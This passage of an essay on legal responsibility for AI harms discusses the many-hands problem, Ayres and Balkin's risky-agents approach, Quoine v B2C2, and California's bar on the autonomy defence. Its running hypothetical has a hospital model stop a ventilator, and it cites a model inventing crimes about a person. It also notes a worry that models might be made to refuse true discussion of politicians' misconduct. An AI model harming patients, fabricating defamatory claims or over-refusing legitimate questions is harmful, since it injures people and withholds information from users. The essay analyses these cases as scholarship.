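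More recent work tends to treat different kinds of responsibility separately. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that AI creates no gap in culpability, but does create gaps in accountability and in "active responsibility", which roughly means making sure beforehand that things go well. On the ward, we might rightly blame the hospital's managers for using a model they had barely tested. Yet there could still be nobody who can explain why it stopped this ventilator, and each department could have thought the testing was another department's job.

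That last failure, which philosophers call the problem of *many hands*, is common in large organisations, with or without learning machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an analysis of the Therac-25 radiation machine that found it hard to blame any one person, because each person's negligence might have been harmless without the others'. Investigators of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 likewise found a mixture of design mistakes, human error, poor training and company culture. Matthias worried that nobody has enough control to be responsible, whereas in these cases many people each had some control.

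Language models that work with little supervision can make responsibility harder to assign. Chiappetta and Mahari describe an "attribution failure" in which the developer lacks the state of mind that a legal rule requires, the user is too far removed from the decision, and the system can't have legal duties. They also point out that people who move into supervising such systems may remain formally responsible but lose the practical ability to understand or interrupt what the systems do. They propose that oversight should increase with a system's score on their test of functional intentionality. A company whose contract-drafting program reached level 3 might require a lawyer to approve important clauses, limit how much the program remembers between drafts, and keep detailed logs. If the lawyer has time to read the clauses, these measures would give somebody real control again.

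Matthias has since put more emphasis on power. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This differs from the problem he described in 2004, because a company that ignores the rules is able to follow them.

### Risky agents without intentions

Courts have to decide cases before philosophers agree on whether machines can have intentions. Many legal rules depend on what a defendant knew or intended, so if a machine does the harmful act and has no intentions, these rules could leave nobody responsible. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, say that the law already has two ways to avoid this result. It can *ascribe* an intention, as when courts treat people who knew their act was practically certain to injure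 someone as if they had wanted the injury. Or it can apply an *objective standard*, under which courts compare what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the defendant was thinking.

Ayres and Balkin recommend that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and that they hold the people who design, maintain and use it to a standard of reasonable care or higher. Under both rules, it is always the people who are liable. Ayres and Balkin compare them to employers, who are liable for what employees do on their behalf and for failing to train or supervise them properly. Nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human employee with a program. If a financial adviser owes clients the highest standard of care, a company that offers the same service through an AI system owes it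 too.

Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. Someone asks a language model to list a person's crimes, and it invents some. In the United States, public figures who sue for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether a model had malice. They would treat the model like a defective product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing the training material, testing the model, filtering its output and warning users. The ordinary rules, with some adjustments, apply to a person who publishes the invented crimes, because that person has intentions. Anyone who writes a prompt to get damaging material about a public figure, true or not, would count as acting with actual malice.

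Ayres and Balkin argue that designers should face a stricter rule than journalists. The law requires proof of malice to protect human freedom, they say, because people who fear being sued for honest mistakes will keep quiet about important matters. A program has no such freedom and feels no fear. But the company behind it can still be sued, and might respond by making its model refuse to discuss politicians' misconduct at all. Users would then lose true information along with the false. Ayres and Balkin do consider the rights of listeners, and say that these don't normally protect a speaker who defames someone with malice, but this doesn't address the worry that careful designers will become too cautious. A court could reduce the problem by not demanding too much when it decides what counts as reasonable care.

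An advantage of their approach is that it would still work if Ward and colleagues are right that some models intend outcomes. Judges could apply the same objective standards, as they do to people whose thoughts they can't read. A court could decide whether the hospital was careless without deciding whether the model meant to stop the ventilator.

### Looking for a state of mind in *Quoine v B2C2*

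The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) took a different approach in *Quoine v B2C2* because the rule it was applying concerned knowledge. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software that Mr Boonen had programmed. If there were too few orders on the exchange for the software to calculate a price, it would offer to sell ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 10 bitcoin per unit, far above the market price. On 19 April 2017, a failure in Quoine's systems left the exchange with hardly any orders. Quoine's platform then automatically closed the positions of some traders who had borrowed money, and bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's.

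Quoine cancelled the trades. It argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that Boonen had planned to profit from such mistakes. A contract can fail if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. This rule was difficult to apply because nobody on either side had known that these contracts were being made.

Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal. The court refused because the traders had chosen to trade through programs and had given up the chance to review each bargain beforehand. Because the programs were deterministic, the court considered the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that his offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The court also considered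 what he or anyone running the software learned later, up to the time the contract was made. Otherwise someone could discover that a program was exploiting a mistake, leave it running, and plead that they had been innocent when they wrote it.

The evidence favoured Boonen. He had chosen the high prices mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had not thought about traders with borrowed money. The next morning he wrote to Quoine reporting a "major" database breakdown, which someone whose trap had worked would not do. The court also doubted that the buyers had made the right kind of mistake, because they were wrong about whether the platform would keep working, not about the terms of the sale. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges upheld the decision that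 Quoine was liable for reversing the trades.

The reasoning closely fits Johnson's account of the landmine. Boonen's offer stayed in the software until events he had not foreseen triggered it, and the court explained it by what he had been trying to do. It is less clear how this method would work for a language model instructed to trade profitably. The model might generate the 10-bitcoin offer itself, and then no programmer would ever have had a state of mind about it. If courts asked only what somebody actually knew, a company could escape the rule by using a less predictable program. Courts could still determine what a reasonable person *should* have known, particularly if the company had seen the model exploit other traders' errors in testing.

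### California's law on the autonomy defence

California bars one defence that Matthias's argument might suggest. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the bill containing this rule became law on 13 October 2025, after the Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

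The law doesn't make anyone liable merely because their AI system was involved in a harm. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, people in the state were already responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, and a plaintiff still has to win under a rule of that kind. Defendants also keep their other defences, including evidence about causation and about whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. They can also present evidence that someone else was partly at fault, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*.

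If the ward were in California, the hospital could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own. It could argue that the clerk's false entry was partly to blame, or that extensive testing had not revealed the problem. The law is therefore compatible with the more careful part of Matthias's argument, that people should not answer for what they could not have foreseen. But it does not allow people to conclude that they are not responsible because the machine acted by itself. Johnson rejected the same inference when she said that people had contrived the landmine's independence.

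### Who to sue

Several legal scholars have sought a middle position between treating AI systems as legal persons and treating them as ordinary tools. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular rule, and apply them to recent lawsuits, including wrongful death claims against a chatbot company. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, they separate legal personhood from the question of how courts attribute intent and responsibility. The system's conduct could then count as intentional while a person or company bore the consequences. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) also propose a legal fiction, theirs for tracing human culpability through systems that act with considerable independence.

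These proposals go further than Ayres and Balkin's presumption because a particular system's behavior could affect whether its conduct counts as intentional. That would be useful where a rule covers only deliberate harm. But it could also bring the dispute about condition 1 into court, with experts disagreeing over whether a chatbot had kept to a goal.

All of these approaches need a human or a company to hold liable. Shruti Rajagopalan questions whether there will always be one, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She points out that legal systems have recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but these have always acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without legal status, and sometimes nobody can identify a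 human responsible for it, a problem that making it a legal person would not solve.

One response is to design AI agents that obey human laws themselves, as *Law-Following AI* proposes. The paper observes that modern law always addresses its commands to human beings, even when it protects animals. Designing agents to obey the law could prevent some harm that no lawsuit would address, but somebody would still have to make developers build them that way. Johnson's landmine presents the same difficulty without any AI. By the time the child steps on it, the soldiers may be dead and their army disbanded, so the best chance of holding anyone to a standard of care was before they laid it.
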